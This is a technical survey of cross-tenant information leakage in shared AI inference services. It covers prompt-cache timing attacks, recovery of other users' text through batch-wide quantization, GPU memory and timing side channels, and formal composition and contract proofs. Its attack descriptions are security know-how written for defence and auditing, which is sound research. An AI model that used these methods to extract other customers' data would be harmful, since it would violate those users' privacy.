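Researchers first proved these theorems for components that each give a single answer. But an AI service answers many requests, and A can switch between components, using a response time from one to decide what to ask another. Vadhan and Wang call this concurrent composition. They prove that if each component's guarantee has δ = 0, switching back and forth doesn't help A, and the advanced and optimal theorems still hold.

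The proof replaces each component with a simpler machine. For any two adjacent datasets, the machine receives only one noisy bit indicating which dataset is real, and from that bit it can answer any series of questions as a component with limit ε would. With ε = 0.01, the bit is right 50.25% of the time. A can therefore learn no more from 100 components than from 100 of these bits, whatever order A asks the questions in.

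For components with δ above 0, Vadhan and Wang prove a weaker result. The limits ε still add, but in the 100-step example the joint δ is 171 times that of one step, rather than 100. They leave open whether the optimal theorem also holds for such components. *Composition Theorems for Interactive Differential Privacy* (2022) takes up that question and shows that switching gives A no advantage in this case either.

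All of these theorems assume that each component uses its own random numbers, which rules out the shared coin of the exclusive-or example. They also require each component to have a finite ε, which an ordinary prompt cache doesn't have. If a cached prompt always returns within 40 milliseconds and an uncached one never does, a single observation reveals whether the prompt was cached, so ε is infinite.

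### The other meaning of "parallel composition"

In the privacy literature, "parallel composition" usually has a different meaning: each component handles a separate part of the data. The joint limit is then the largest of the individual limits. For example, suppose three hospitals each publish a statistic about their own patients with ε = 0.1, and no patient attends more than one hospital. Each patient's data affects only one statistic, so the limit for all three together is 0.1, not 0.3.

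The undivided limit in Fields's lemma has this form, since it depends only on the largest pairwise value. But a batch is nearly the opposite situation, because data from all the principals enters the same computation. The privacy theorem would apply if every tenant had a separate server, nothing one tenant did affected another's server, and nobody's data influenced how the rest of the data was divided. If a load balancer moves A to another machine whenever B is busy, A's new location reveals something about B, even though the two never share a machine.

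### Measured leaks through prompt caches

The clearest evidence on real services concerns prompt caches. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. In the test for sharing between customers, one account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and an unrelated account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 response times for the second account's prompts with 250 for completely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared the cached prompts between unrelated customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the findings.

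Large providers now describe caches that are separate for each customer. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 101* and Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* both say that caches are shared only within an organisation. Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page says that caches for Claude models on its platform are shared only within a project.

These rules can fail when a customer reaches the provider through an intermediary. *CacheProbe* (2026) tested three providers directly and then through OpenRouter, a gateway that forwards requests to many model providers. It used two separate accounts and the gateway's default credentials.

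| Provider | Two accounts, direct access | Two accounts through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cached tokens reported for 100% of requests |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Clear difference in response times (p = 4 × 10⁻¹⁵) |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached tokens reported for 4.8% of requests |

This probably happens because many of the gateway's customers reach the provider under one identity. The provider follows its rule of isolating organisations from each other, but it can't isolate customers who appear to it as one organisation. *KeyPooling* (2026), which studies such relays, describes the security boundary as a composition of identities. A relay could avoid the problem by giving each customer a separate credential with the provider.

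Groq's result also shows that testing only response times can miss cache sharing. When *CacheProbe* sent repeated prompts directly from one account, cached prompts took longer than new ones, although the cache was working. Through the gateway, the timing difference wasn't statistically significant. The provider's own count of cached tokens revealed the sharing.

### What an attacker can learn from a cache hit

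*Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the timing signal on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with a 7-billion-parameter model. For a 2,119-token prompt, the model took 149.6 milliseconds to produce the first token when the prompt was new and 32.8 milliseconds when it was cached.

The harm depends on what the attacker already knows. Current versions of vLLM match prompts in blocks of 16 tokens by default, so an attacker reconstructing free text has to guess 16 tokens at once, which could take up to about 10⁸³ attempts. But many business prompts follow a fixed template, such as a request to show the transactions of a certain account. If the attacker knows the template, an eight-digit account number leaves only 10⁸ possibilities. Matching in blocks also doesn't prevent the attacker from checking, with a single request, whether someone has recently asked about a particular account.

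Other customers' traffic makes the timing signal less reliable. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) reports tests on a live vLLM server. With only the server's ordinary traffic, a cached prompt was faster than an uncached one in 79% of paired measurements. Adding two busy clients reduced this to 63%, and adding eight reduced it to 59%, where chance alone would give 50%.

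The remaining signal may still be enough for a patient attacker. If nine independent measurements are each right 63% of the time, the majority is right about 80% of the time. Heavy traffic would be a poor defence, because the provider can't control how much noise other customers produce, and Abu Bakar doesn't claim that it is one. Two pilot tests with SGLang, another serving program, were inconclusive.

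### Defences for shared caches

The simplest defence is a salt, a value that the server mixes into the labels of cached blocks. Addagada derives a different salt for each principal from a secret key, so identical prompts from A and B have different labels and A can never hit B's entries. vLLM already supports salts. Addagada tested this defence only in simulation, but that seems a minor weakness because the mechanism is so simple. A salt doesn't stop principals from competing for cache space, so B's activity can still push out A's entries and slow A down.

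Salting every block also gives up the time saved on text that all customers share, such as a long set of standard instructions. Addagada proposes starting the salt at the first block that differs between customers. For 2,000 shared tokens and 119 private ones, the estimated first-token time is 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps about 93% of the benefit of full sharing. The unsalted part still reveals that someone has used the standard text recently. This matters little if every customer uses that text, but if only one clinic did, it would reveal when that clinic is active.

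Semantic caches need a different defence. They store finished answers and return one whenever a new question is similar enough in meaning, so there are no exact labels to salt. Addagada instead gives each principal a separate search index.

*CachePrune* (2026) tries to share only the entries that aren't sensitive. It aims to stop attackers from directly recovering tokens it has identified as sensitive, so a name or diagnosis that its detector misses remains exposed. Abu Bakar reports that a similar system, SafeKV, stops over 94% of attacks on average. Neither approach gives the bound on leakage that a composition theorem needs.

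A provider could also keep sharing the whole cache and delay fast answers until they take as long as slow ones. *Where the Savings Go* (2026) shows that even when this delay disguises the response time of a cache hit, the hit can still be detected from the timing of other requests. The server still does less work when it finds a prompt in the cache, and the time it saves affects requests running alongside. An attacker can therefore send a probe and measure the timing of other requests instead of the probe's own.

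The paper tested this with replayed traffic from real services. It reports the attacker's advantage, which is 0 if the attacker can only guess whether a secret is cached and 1 if the attacker can always tell. When the background traffic was mostly short requests, the advantage was at least 0.98 for secrets of 256 to 4,096 tokens. When the background traffic was recorded conversations at three quarters of the server's capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98 over three runs. A test of the probe alone could find almost no leakage in such a system, because the signal is in the timing of the requests served alongside it.

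### Leaks through a shared batch

Even without a cache, principals in a batch can affect each other through rounding. Many servers save time and memory by quantizing the values inside a model, which means rounding them to a small set of levels. In dynamic quantization, the server chooses the levels while it runs. If it chooses one set for the whole batch, it divides the range between the batch's smallest and largest values into 255 equal steps.

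Suppose A's values lie between −1 and 1, and one of them is 0.31. If B's values lie in the same range, the steps are 0.0078 wide and A's value becomes 0.314. If B's largest value is 2, the steps are 0.0118 wide and A's value becomes 0.306. A can't see these internal values but can see their effect on the model's next-token probabilities.

*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect to recover another user's text. The attacker's request shares a batch with the victim's, and the attacker records the probability of the most likely token at each step. The attacker then runs the same model and tries candidate tokens one at a time in the victim's place until the probability matches the recorded one. Each recovered token helps predict the next, which shortens the search. The researchers made 100 attempts in each setting and stopped any that took more than four hours.

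| Model | Victim's text | Attempts completed | Tokens recovered correctly | Average guesses per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories, 1 million parameters | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

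The percentages of recovered tokens cover only the completed attempts, so the second row looks much better than it is. The models are also far smaller than those in commercial services, and each batch contained only the attacker and the victim.

Foerster and colleagues answer the last objection: an attacker can fill all the other places in a larger batch with copies of one request, so a batch of 32 works like a batch of two. A provider who measures the leak between two customers with 30 ordinary requests in the batch would underestimate the leak under this attack.

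Noise is a bigger obstacle in practice. The experiments accepted a match only if the logarithms of the probabilities agreed to within one millionth, but the probabilities varied noticeably when Foerster and colleagues sent the same prompt 20 times to a commercial service through OpenRouter, with random sampling supposedly switched off. They have not shown that the attack works on a service like this.

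The server can easily remove the leak by choosing separate rounding levels for each token, so that B's values no longer affect the rounding of A's. Many servers already do this because it is more accurate and can be faster. But Foerster and colleagues found that ONNX Runtime, PyTorch and vLLM's online mode for 8-bit floating-point numbers still use one set of levels for the whole batch by default when they quantize dynamically.

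This repair closes only one of the channels between requests in a batch. Another arises in models that send each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. When an expert can take only a limited number of tokens, one user's tokens can displace another's. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers used this competition to steal prompts, and other work in which they degraded or steered other users' answers.

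Giving each principal a separate batch would remove all the channels that run through a shared batch. Fields requires this at Tier 2, together with separate cache memory and constant response times, and estimates that the whole tier would reduce throughput by 40 to 60%.

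## Cross-layer composition: hardware, inference engine and application

Fields's third lemma covers the layers of an AI service. It treats them as a chain that starts with the hardware, continues through the inference engine and ends with the application. For these three layers, the lemma limits the system's leakage to

ε(hardware) × γ(engine) × γ(application) + ε(engine) × γ(application) + ε(application).

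This is the first sum in his lemma for tool calls, without the interaction terms. It works if the combined leak is at most the sum of the leaks from each layer, and if A observes only what comes out at the top of the chain. In a real service, A can often observe the lower layers too.

### Layers that A can bypass

Suppose the hardware leaks 1 nat about B, the other layers add no leakage of their own, and the engine and the application each have a gain of 0.1. The formula gives 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 nats. That may be right for a customer who sees only the application's answers. But a tenant who runs a program on the same GPU can read the full 1 nat before the layers above weaken it. A developer who calls the engine directly gets up to 0.1 nats. Anyone who times the responses also observes the lower layers, whatever the application does to the text.

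Leakage can also start in the application, which sends B's data down to the hardware when it works on it, and there the data can affect running times. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives several short programs whose running time may reveal a secret.

| Program | When its running time reveals something about the secret |
|---|---|
| Waits 1 second or 100 seconds, depending on the secret | On any reasonable processor |
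| Multiplies a number by the secret | If the processor multiplies some numbers faster, such as zero |
| Reads memory at an address given by the secret | If the processor has a data cache, for example |
| Checks that an index lies within an array before reading there, with secrets stored outside the array | If the processor runs ahead of the check and has no countermeasures |

In the last three rows, the leak requires both the program and the processor. It is therefore hard to assign the hardware its own ε, because the same processor leaks nothing with one program and a great deal with another. An auditor who wants a single number has to assume the worst program, which may be able to leak every secret it handles.

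### The weakest link

Fields adds that if any layer's leakage is infinite, so is the whole system's. He calls this the "weakest link" property and concludes that software isolation is meaningless without hardware isolation.

The lemma can't support this claim because it gives only an upper limit. If the limit is infinite, we learn nothing about the actual leakage, which may be small. Suppose the hardware gives the engine an exact copy of B's secret bit, so the divergence at that point is infinite. If the engine flips the bit 10% of the time before passing it on, no output is more than nine times as likely under one secret as under the other, so the divergence after the engine is at most ln 9, or about 2.2 nats.

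The leak may also contain nothing secret by the time anyone can read it. A GPU that never clears its memory fails clause AI-5, but if the engine overwrites its own data at the end of every job, the next tenant learns nothing about the previous one from that memory. The same is true if the only data left behind is a public model's weights.

Fields is right that a hardware fault can undo the isolation provided by the layers above. Suppose an engineer measures the engine's leakage as zero on a machine where the GPU keeps each tenant out of the others' memory. On a GPU that doesn't, the same engine may leak any amount. The fault has changed ε(engine), which the lemma treats as a fixed number. So before adding up the layers' leakage, an engineer needs to know what each layer's result assumes about the layer below.

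### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known case of such an assumption comes from seL4, a small operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. In 2013, the paper *seL4*, by Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, presented a machine-checked proof that this kernel can stop programs in separate partitions from learning each other's secrets. The proof covers the 8,830 lines of C code that implement the kernel, and it holds even if every program running on the kernel is malicious and all of them work together.

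The theorem is a variant of noninterference. If two system states agree on the scheduler and on everything allowed to influence A's partition, but differ in B's secrets, then A's partition must have the same contents in both cases after any number of steps. A may still know that B exists and when B runs, because the kernel runs the partitions on a fixed schedule.

Murray and colleagues proved this for an abstract specification of the kernel, then carried the result over to the C code by refinement, meaning the code does only what the specification allows. They estimate this saved about 90% of the effort. But refinement doesn't preserve secrecy by itself, as in the earlier example, where a programmer lets B's load decide the order of requests.

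Murray and colleagues therefore removed every open choice whose outcome a program could observe. This took about 23 person-months, nearly as much as the 26 they spent on the information-flow proof. The work also exposed several places where the kernel's internal memory affected what programs observed.

Other channels led to rules for configuring the system. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last permission to use it disappears, so one partition might detect whether another still held a permission. The operator has to prevent this by keeping a spare copy of each shared permission where no partition can reach it.

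Below the C code, the proof rests on Murray and colleagues' assumptions that the compiler, 450 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all work correctly, and that devices can't access memory directly. They explain that if someone moved the kernel to a processor with extra registers and forgot to clear them when switching between partitions, one program could read what another had left behind. The proof might still hold despite this channel, because its model of the hardware wouldn't contain those registers.

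The model also leaves out detailed timing. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that seL4 had timing channels when they published the proof. Partitions shared caches, and a program could delay the next partition's turn by making a system call just before its own turn ended.

### Processors that compute correctly and still leak

The Spectre attacks exploited timing of this kind. To save time, a processor predicts which branch a program will take and runs ahead. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the cache still holds traces of the memory it touched. In the last program of Reineke's table, the processor may run ahead of the check, read a secret from outside the array and use it to choose which memory to load next. The program's result is correct, but its running time can depend on the secret.

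Fields illustrates the lemma mainly with Spectre. In his account, seL4 has zero software leakage, but Spectre makes the hardware leakage positive, so the system leaks. He attributes this to hardware that deviates from its specification. But a processor's instruction set, the specification programmers rely on, defines the results of each instruction and normally doesn't specify how long it takes. As Reineke points out, a hardware designer can introduce a new leak without breaking any of the instruction set's guarantees.

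Spectre doesn't contradict the seL4 theorem either, because Murray and colleagues had excluded timing channels. The zero in Fields's account applies to an observer without a precise clock, and the positive number applies to an observer with one. A spy who times memory accesses reads the state of the cache directly. The leak doesn't have to pass through any output of seL4, so the layers aren't in series here.

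### Protecting time as well as memory

*Time Protection* (2018) proposed that operating systems should prevent timing leaks as they protect memory. Programs belong to security domains, and domains never share hardware state that could affect timing. The kernel resets the state of hardware that domains use in turn, such as the caches inside a processor core, at every switch. It divides larger caches outside the core by assigning each domain memory that maps to a different part of the cache. A reset can take longer when there is more data to write back, so its length would reveal something about the previous domain. To prevent this, the kernel waits until the longest possible reset time has passed.

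The design worked well in an experimental version of seL4, but the processors limited it. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) reports that mainstream x86 and Arm chips had no instruction that could reset some of the state in their branch predictors and prefetchers, which anticipate a program's next steps. Other researchers later added a suitable instruction to an open-source RISC-V processor and found that it closed every known timing channel on that processor while increasing the chip's area by 0.4%.

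*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that time protection could be proved for hardware that honours a suitable contract with the operating system. Timing depends on the exact order of memory accesses, which hardware makers don't specify, so Buckley and colleagues work instead with the set of all addresses that a domain might access. If the whole set lies inside the domain's own part of memory, their argument holds for any order of accesses to those addresses. The set can include addresses that the domain never uses, as long as they are also in that part.

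Buckley and colleagues' theorem guarantees time protection for any system if its model tracks these addresses and its hardware meets a list of requirements. In 2023, they had not yet connected the theorem to the main seL4 proofs, and they considered only a single processor core and domains that are completely isolated from each other.

An AI service with continuous batching breaks the pattern more fundamentally. Requests in a batch use the hardware at the same time, so resetting it between turns can't isolate their domains from each other. A provider could give each tenant a turn alone on the GPU, or divide all the hardware that affects timing, but either would lose much of the efficiency that makes batching attractive.

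### Contracts between hardware and software

A leakage contract describes what each instruction in a program may reveal when it runs. Reineke gives a simple example in which every multiplication reveals its second operand and every memory access reveals its address. Hardware satisfies the contract if any two runs that reveal the same things under the contract also look the same to the attacker, provided that both start with the same hidden hardware state, such as cache contents.

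For example, a processor might take one clock cycle to divide by 0 or 1 and 32 cycles to divide by any other number. It satisfies a contract under which each division reveals its divisor. This contract allows more leakage than occurs, since the attacker can tell only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor violates a contract under which each division reveals only the number being divided, because the attacker can distinguish division by 0 from division by 42.

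The programmer must keep secrets out of whatever the contract reveals. Under the first of these contracts, a program may divide a secret number by 7 but may not divide 7 by a secret number. If the program reveals no secrets under the contract and the hardware satisfies the contract, then the program reveals no secrets to the attacker on that hardware. This theorem requires both results to use the same contract, and its conclusion covers the same attacker as the hardware's guarantee, whereas Fields's lemma assigns separate leakages to the program and the hardware.

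Before Spectre, cryptographic programmers generally didn't let secrets affect which branch a program takes, which address it reads or how long an instruction runs. These rules amount to a contract, and Spectre showed that modern processors didn't satisfy it. A program could be secure under the contract and still leak, because the theorem also requires the processor to satisfy the contract.

An ordinary language model would fail these rules even on perfect hardware. It usually starts by looking up each token in a table, at an address that depends on the token. Under a contract that reveals addresses, these lookups reveal the whole prompt. An engineer could make the model read the entire table every time, but would then have to do the same for every other step that depends on the text, including the choice of experts in models that use them. The contract makes no allowance for small leaks,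 so a single such lookup is enough to fail.

Reineke reports proofs of contract satisfaction for several small open-source processors, but says that current methods don't scale to complex commercial ones. Because commercial designs are also secret, outside researchers can only test these processors, for example by generating pairs of runs that should look alike under a contract and checking whether they do. Such tests have found previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Arm and Intel now offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time for all data, but Reineke says that expressing these guarantees precisely as contracts is an open problem, partly because they don't rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution.

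### One proof from program to circuit

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) covers hardware and software in a single machine-checked theorem. The hardware is a small RISC processor design that runs ahead of branches and handles interrupts and input and output. The software is an existing implementation of the Salsa20 encryption algorithm. The theorem shows that changing the key, the message or any other data in memory can't change the timing of the processor's signals in any clock cycle.

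The proof must also cover behavior that the specification leaves open. For example, an instruction set doesn't fix exactly when a processor responds to an interrupt. A processor that responds at once only if a secret bit is 1 complies with the instruction set but still leaks the bit. Lau and colleagues let designers choose this timing but require it to depend only on public information. They show that it does with a "shadow" copy of the processor, which runs on dummy data in place of the secrets and receives only the information that the contract reveals. If the shadow always has the same timing as the real processor, the secrets can't have affected the timing.

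The contract doesn't appear in the combined theorem, so nobody has to trust that the contract is right. If the contract omitted something important, the hardware proof or the software proof would fail, so the two couldn't produce a false guarantee. This is an advantage over two separate certificates, where a mistake in the shared assumptions could go unnoticed.

Lau and colleagues still have to trust the proof checker, a model of the memory system and of the outside world, and a 200-line program that translates the design into a standard hardware language. Their processor has a minimal instruction set and a single hardware thread. They don't consider power consumption or physical attacks, and they haven't tested the processor as part of a complete chip. The work is far from covering a GPU that serves many tenants, but it does show that a proof of secrecy can extend from software to a circuit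 design.

### What GPUs promise

Fields writes that no GPU architecture has a formal specification or a formal proof of any isolation property. If so, an engine that relies on the GPU to separate tenants is in a worse position than seL4, because its designers can't state exactly what they are assuming.

LeftoverLocals, the 2024 finding about uncleared memory on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs, is an example. According to Fields, the usual programming models leave the contents of this memory "undefined" when a program starts, so it may contain another program's data. The affected GPUs therefore broke none of their guarantees. This is almost the same fault as the forgotten registers that Murray and colleagues had warned about a decade earlier. Fields notes that NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs passed the test because of an implementation choice, not a guarantee, so a later design could fail it without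 breaking the specification. He also cites 2013 research that recovered encryption keys earlier programs had left in GPU memory.

Clause AI-5 is meant to close this gap, but its wording is too strict. After A frees a region of memory, the clause forbids anyone from ever reading a value other than zero there, so B would violate it by storing a number in the region and reading it back. A better rule would require that what B reads depends only on what B has written. Even then, B might learn something from how long the GPU takes to clear A's data, unless the GPU always takes the same time.

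NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into partitions, each with its own processing units, cache banks and memory controllers. The partitions still share the scheduler, the connection to the rest of the computer, the power supply and the cooling. Fields lists these as possible side channels but gives no measurement of a leak between partitions. He cites a 2018 study in which programs on the same GPU communicated by competing for cache space, which separate cache banks should make harder. Competition for a shared connection is harder to prevent, and the work on time protection for ordinary processors doesn't cover it either.

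Confidential computing is meant to protect a tenant's data even from the machine's operator. The hardware keeps the data in a trusted execution environment, an area that other software can't read, and issues an attestation, a signed statement of what is running there. Fields reports that MOLE, an attack published in 2025, used a small controller built into the GPU to extract encryption keys and falsify attestations. A false attestation is especially harmful to a cross-layer argument because the layers above use it to check whether their assumptions hold.

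Fields is inconsistent about whether Tier 2, which relies on trusted execution environments, stops MOLE. He says that Tier 2 protects against all the attacks in his survey, which includes MOLE, but a few lines later he lists attacks like MOLE among those it doesn't stop.

### What a cross-layer argument needs

The results for each layer of an AI service can be combined only if they all concern the same observer. Suppose the application's developers limit B's effect on the text that A receives, the engine's developers limit B's effect on average delays, and the GPU's maker tests for leftover data. These results don't add up to a limit on what A can learn from the text, delays and leftover data together. It is safest to assume the strongest observer that any customer could be. By the data-processing inequality, a limit for that observer also covers anyone who sees only a processed version of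 what that observer sees. If tenants can run their own programs on the GPU, this observer sees much more than text and response times.

Secrecy must also still hold when each specification is implemented. The designers of an inference engine could use Granite's remedy and make the choices that a specification leaves open, such as which requests share a batch or where a cache block goes in memory, depend only on information that A is allowed to have. If the scheduler chooses at random, B's data must not affect the probabilities.

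The layers may also describe the same event in different terms, so the argument has to include a translation between them. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) provides one for robots. The lowest layer of a robot's controller deals with continuous motion, a middle layer with positions at regular intervals, and the top layer with the choice of regions to visit. Each layer has a contract, and explicit maps connect its signals to those of the next. If every layer meets its contract, the whole controller achieves its goal.

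The maps discard detail, which is acceptable for steering a robot as long as the errors stay within a stated tolerance, but more dangerous for secrecy. If the upper layer's model records a GPU's activity once per second, it may miss a pattern lasting a few milliseconds that a tenant with a faster clock can see. To make a cross-layer argument about leakage, one would have to show that whatever the map discards is either invisible to A or independent of B's secrets.

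Finally, the argument has to include every direct path from a layer to an observer, and count the leakage where the observer reads it. In the example at the start of this section, the leakage to the tenant who runs a program on the GPU is 1 nat. If the same tenant also sees the application's answers, the total is still 1 nat, since the answers contain only a processed copy of the same leak. If the application has its own access to B's data, it can add to that total.

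A provider can reduce the number of paths by sharing less. In Fields, Tier 3 gives each principal a separate GPU, at an estimated 5 to 10 times the cost of Tier 0. This removes the paths through GPU memory and caches, and those between partitions. It wouldn't necessarily have prevented the misrouted responses at Google's Vertex AI, because customers with separate GPUs can still share a proxy.

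## Contracts and audits: what a system-level certificate would need

A leakage contract lets a chip designer and a programmer prove results separately and then combine them. Assume-guarantee contracts extend this idea to any kind of component. Each contract states what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain conditions. Contracts are the main alternative to a gain condition. An engineer checks that each part delivers what the next one relies on, instead of calculating how much leakage each part passes on.

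### How contracts fit together

Shali, Heidema and colleagues (2022), in *Series composition of simulation-based assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems*, define contracts exactly for linear control systems. The assumptions describe the environments in which a component has to work. The component implements the contract if, in every such environment, the combined behaviour of component and environment stays within the guarantees. An engineer can check all these environments at once by treating the assumptions themselves as one very permissive environment. A supplier can replace a contract with a stricter one, which accepts at least the same environments and promises at least as much in them.

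A component can't guarantee anything about its own inputs beyond what its assumptions already ensure. An inference engine, for example, can't guarantee that prompts contain none of B's data. Only the software that assembles the prompts can. If A receives B's record, an auditor can then ask whether the engine broke its guarantee or the prompt-assembly software broke the engine's assumption.

Ordinary contracts describe single runs, so they can't express noninterference. Incer and colleagues solve this with contracts that specify acceptable components instead of acceptable runs. They also define a quotient, which computes the requirement for a missing part from the requirement for the whole system and the contracts of the parts already chosen. A provider that has bought an engine could in principle use a quotient to work out what its proxy must do. This requires a precise description of the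 engine's behaviour, which nobody has for a large language model.

### Promises that go in a circle

Suppose an agent's contract requires it to write nothing about B as long as its memory contains nothing about B, and the memory's contract requires it to contain nothing about B as long as the agent writes nothing about B. Together these contracts don't guarantee that B's data never appears, even though each supplies the other's condition. If the memory starts with a record about B from an earlier session, the agent can read the record and write it back, and the memory can store it again, forever. Neither component violates its contract, because neither condition was ever met.

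The missing argument is an induction over rounds. Someone has to check that the memory is clean at the start. One promise must then guarantee that if the memory is clean in round n, the agent's output is clean in round n. Another must guarantee that if that output is clean, the memory is clean in round n + 1. Together, the check and the promises imply that the memory and the output are clean in every round. This argument doesn't work for promises without a deadline. If two agents each promise to delete B's data once the other has done so, both can wait forever without breaking their promises.

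The argument also fails if even one record leaks, because that violates both conditions. The corrected gain condition is less strict and can be used to show that a small leak dies out.

Two parts can also create a forbidden flow that neither creates alone. Bartocci, Ferrère and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Flow Interfaces*, give an example from a car's anti-theft system. The component must not pass the secret key to the car's data bus. Its environment must not pass the key to the engine's control unit or to the immobiliser, the device that blocks the ignition. The following steps break neither rule:

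1. The component sends the key to a debugging port.
2. The environment passes data from the debugging port to the control unit.
3. The component passes data from the control unit to the bus.

The key has now reached the bus. Bartocci and colleagues therefore add a third kind of rule, called a property, for which the component and its environment are jointly responsible. A contract is well formed only if the flows allowed to the component and the flows allowed to the environment cannot alternate to form a path that violates a property. Banning the first step would repair this contract, but banning only the second or only the third would not, because the key could still reach the bus through the immobiliser.

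Bartocci and colleagues prove that compatible, well-formed contracts combine into a well-formed contract, that the order of assembly doesn't matter, and that separate teams can refine their parts independently. These theorems cover loops, so they come close to what an isolation audit needs.

But a flow in this theory is either present or absent, and the theory leaves open what counts as one. The paper offers one reading in which two variables are independent if every combination of their values is possible. The file server that reveals the right letter 99.9% of the time would pass that test. If any influence counts as a flow, the server fails, but so does an engine that lets B's values even slightly affect the rounding of A's.

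### Failure rates in a chain

Fields bases the certificates in *CRSA-1* on contracts that may sometimes fail. Each contract has a failure rate δ, the probability that the component breaks its guarantee although its assumptions hold. Each connection has a mismatch rate m, the probability that one stage's guarantee doesn't satisfy the next stage's assumption. For a chain, the overall failure rate is at most

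1 − (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂)…(1 − δₖ) × (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)…(1 − mₖ₋₁).

If five stages each fail 1% of the time and four connections each have a 1% mismatch, the combined failure rate is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%.

The rule rests on the unstated assumption that each stage's failure rate still holds on the inputs the previous stage produces. Fields defines the failure rate as an average over a component's inputs, and the previous stage can change which inputs are common. Suppose a summariser accepts any text but exposes B's data whenever a document contains a table. If 1% of the test documents contain tables, its failure rate is 1%. Now suppose its input comes from a retriever that also fails 1% of the time and formats every document as a table. The retriever's output is still text, so there is no mismatch, and the rule gives a combined failure rate of about 2%, when the true rate is 100%.

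Fields says that assumptions should apply to whole distributions of inputs. His rule is sound if the failure rate holds for every distribution the assumptions allow. But an auditor then has to show much more than that the retriever outputs text.

The component's maker can prove a failure rate that holds for every allowed input, including inputs chosen by an attacker. Alternatively, the auditor can measure the failure rate on the previous stage's actual outputs and repeat the measurement when that stage changes. If the live inputs differ from the test inputs by a total variation distance of 0.03, a measured rate of 1% can rise to at most 4%.

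Fields has a separate rule for routers, which at least lets the calculation include the proxy. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time, a router sends 2% of requests to the wrong model, and a misrouted request violates that model's assumptions half the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 51%, or 2%, which is double the rate without misrouting.

When components vote, the rule can make the system look safer than its parts. If three agents each fail 1% of the time and the majority decides, the vote is wrong 0.03% of the time. This assumes independent failures, which Fields calls optimistic for components that share infrastructure. Voting also doesn't undo a disclosure. If each agent can send e-mail, the chance that at least one of them sends out B's data is about 3%.

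### A weaker premise with a stronger bound

For loops, Fields allows a certificate in two cases. In the first, an output that keeps the guarantee always leads to an acceptable next input. In the second, which he calls contractive, such an output leads to an unacceptable next input with probability at most γ. The table gives his bounds for a component that fails once in 10,000 rounds.

| Premise about the feedback | Fields's bound after 1,000 rounds |
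|---|---|
| The next input is always acceptable | 9.5% |
| The next input may be unacceptable up to half the time (γ = 0.5) | 0.02% |

The second premise is weaker than the first, so it can't justify a bound that is almost 500 times lower. Any loop that satisfies the first premise also satisfies the second. This includes a loop whose rounds fail independently, which has a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. The formulas disagree even when γ is zero and the two premises about the next input coincide. The second formula then gives 0.01% for any number of rounds.

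The true risk under the second premise can be much higher than either figure. A component's guarantee doesn't cover unacceptable inputs, so half of all runs could fail at the first feedback step and 99.9% within ten steps.

Fields adds that the "guarantee degradation per iteration" must also be contractive, but he doesn't define this, and his theorem on loops covers only the first case. He may mean that a failure persists into the next round with probability γ and otherwise ends. The chance that the system is in a failed state at a given moment then settles at δ/(1 − γ), which is indeed 0.02%. That number could be useful for a machine that recovers from its errors, but it is the wrong one for confidentiality, because A keeps whatever it has read.

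The formula for the first case gives a limit on how long an agent may run. If the failure rate is one in 10,000 per round and the chance of failure over the whole run must stay below 1%, the agent can take about 100 rounds. For 1,000 rounds, the rate would have to be about one in 100,000. To show that rate by testing at the usual 95% confidence level, an engineer would need roughly 300,000 independent rounds without a failure.

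Fields also gives every contract an expiry time. A chain's certificate expires as soon as any of its contracts does, which makes sense if models and their inputs drift. For a loop, he divides the time by the number of rounds without explaining why, so a contract valid for an hour would give a 1,000-round agent a certificate valid for 3.6 seconds.

### What the certificate records

In *CRSA-1*, each model signs a record of every step, and the records form a chain that nobody can alter without detection. Each record includes how much of the "safety budget", the failure rate allowed for the whole system, has been used so far. When the total exceeds the budget, the next component must refuse the input. But the total is calculated from the failure rates the operator declared. If the summariser's declared rate is 1% and its true rate is 100%, the summariser still adds only 1% to the total. Fields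 acknowledges that attestation proves how a system was configured, not how it behaved.

The records also include five measurements of each model's health: the randomness of its output, the stability of its training, its sensitivity to small changes in input, its drift from a reference distribution, and heat-related errors in its memory chips. None of them measures what B can learn about A or change in A's results. A model could pass all five while showing A a record that belongs to B. Fields addresses isolation separately, with the gain matrix and his limits on shared hardware.

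### Three layers of probabilistic contracts

In a related proposal from formal verification, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that an agent needs three separately certified checks. Their example is a care-home robot that a caregiver sends to visit residents and bring them water.

1. Before the robot acts, the first layer checks its plan against the caregiver's request, the home's rules and ethical limits.
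2. When the robot has observed its surroundings, the second layer checks whether it may operate there. For example, it blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way.
3. While the robot moves, the third layer limits its speed and force and stops it if someone steps in front of it.

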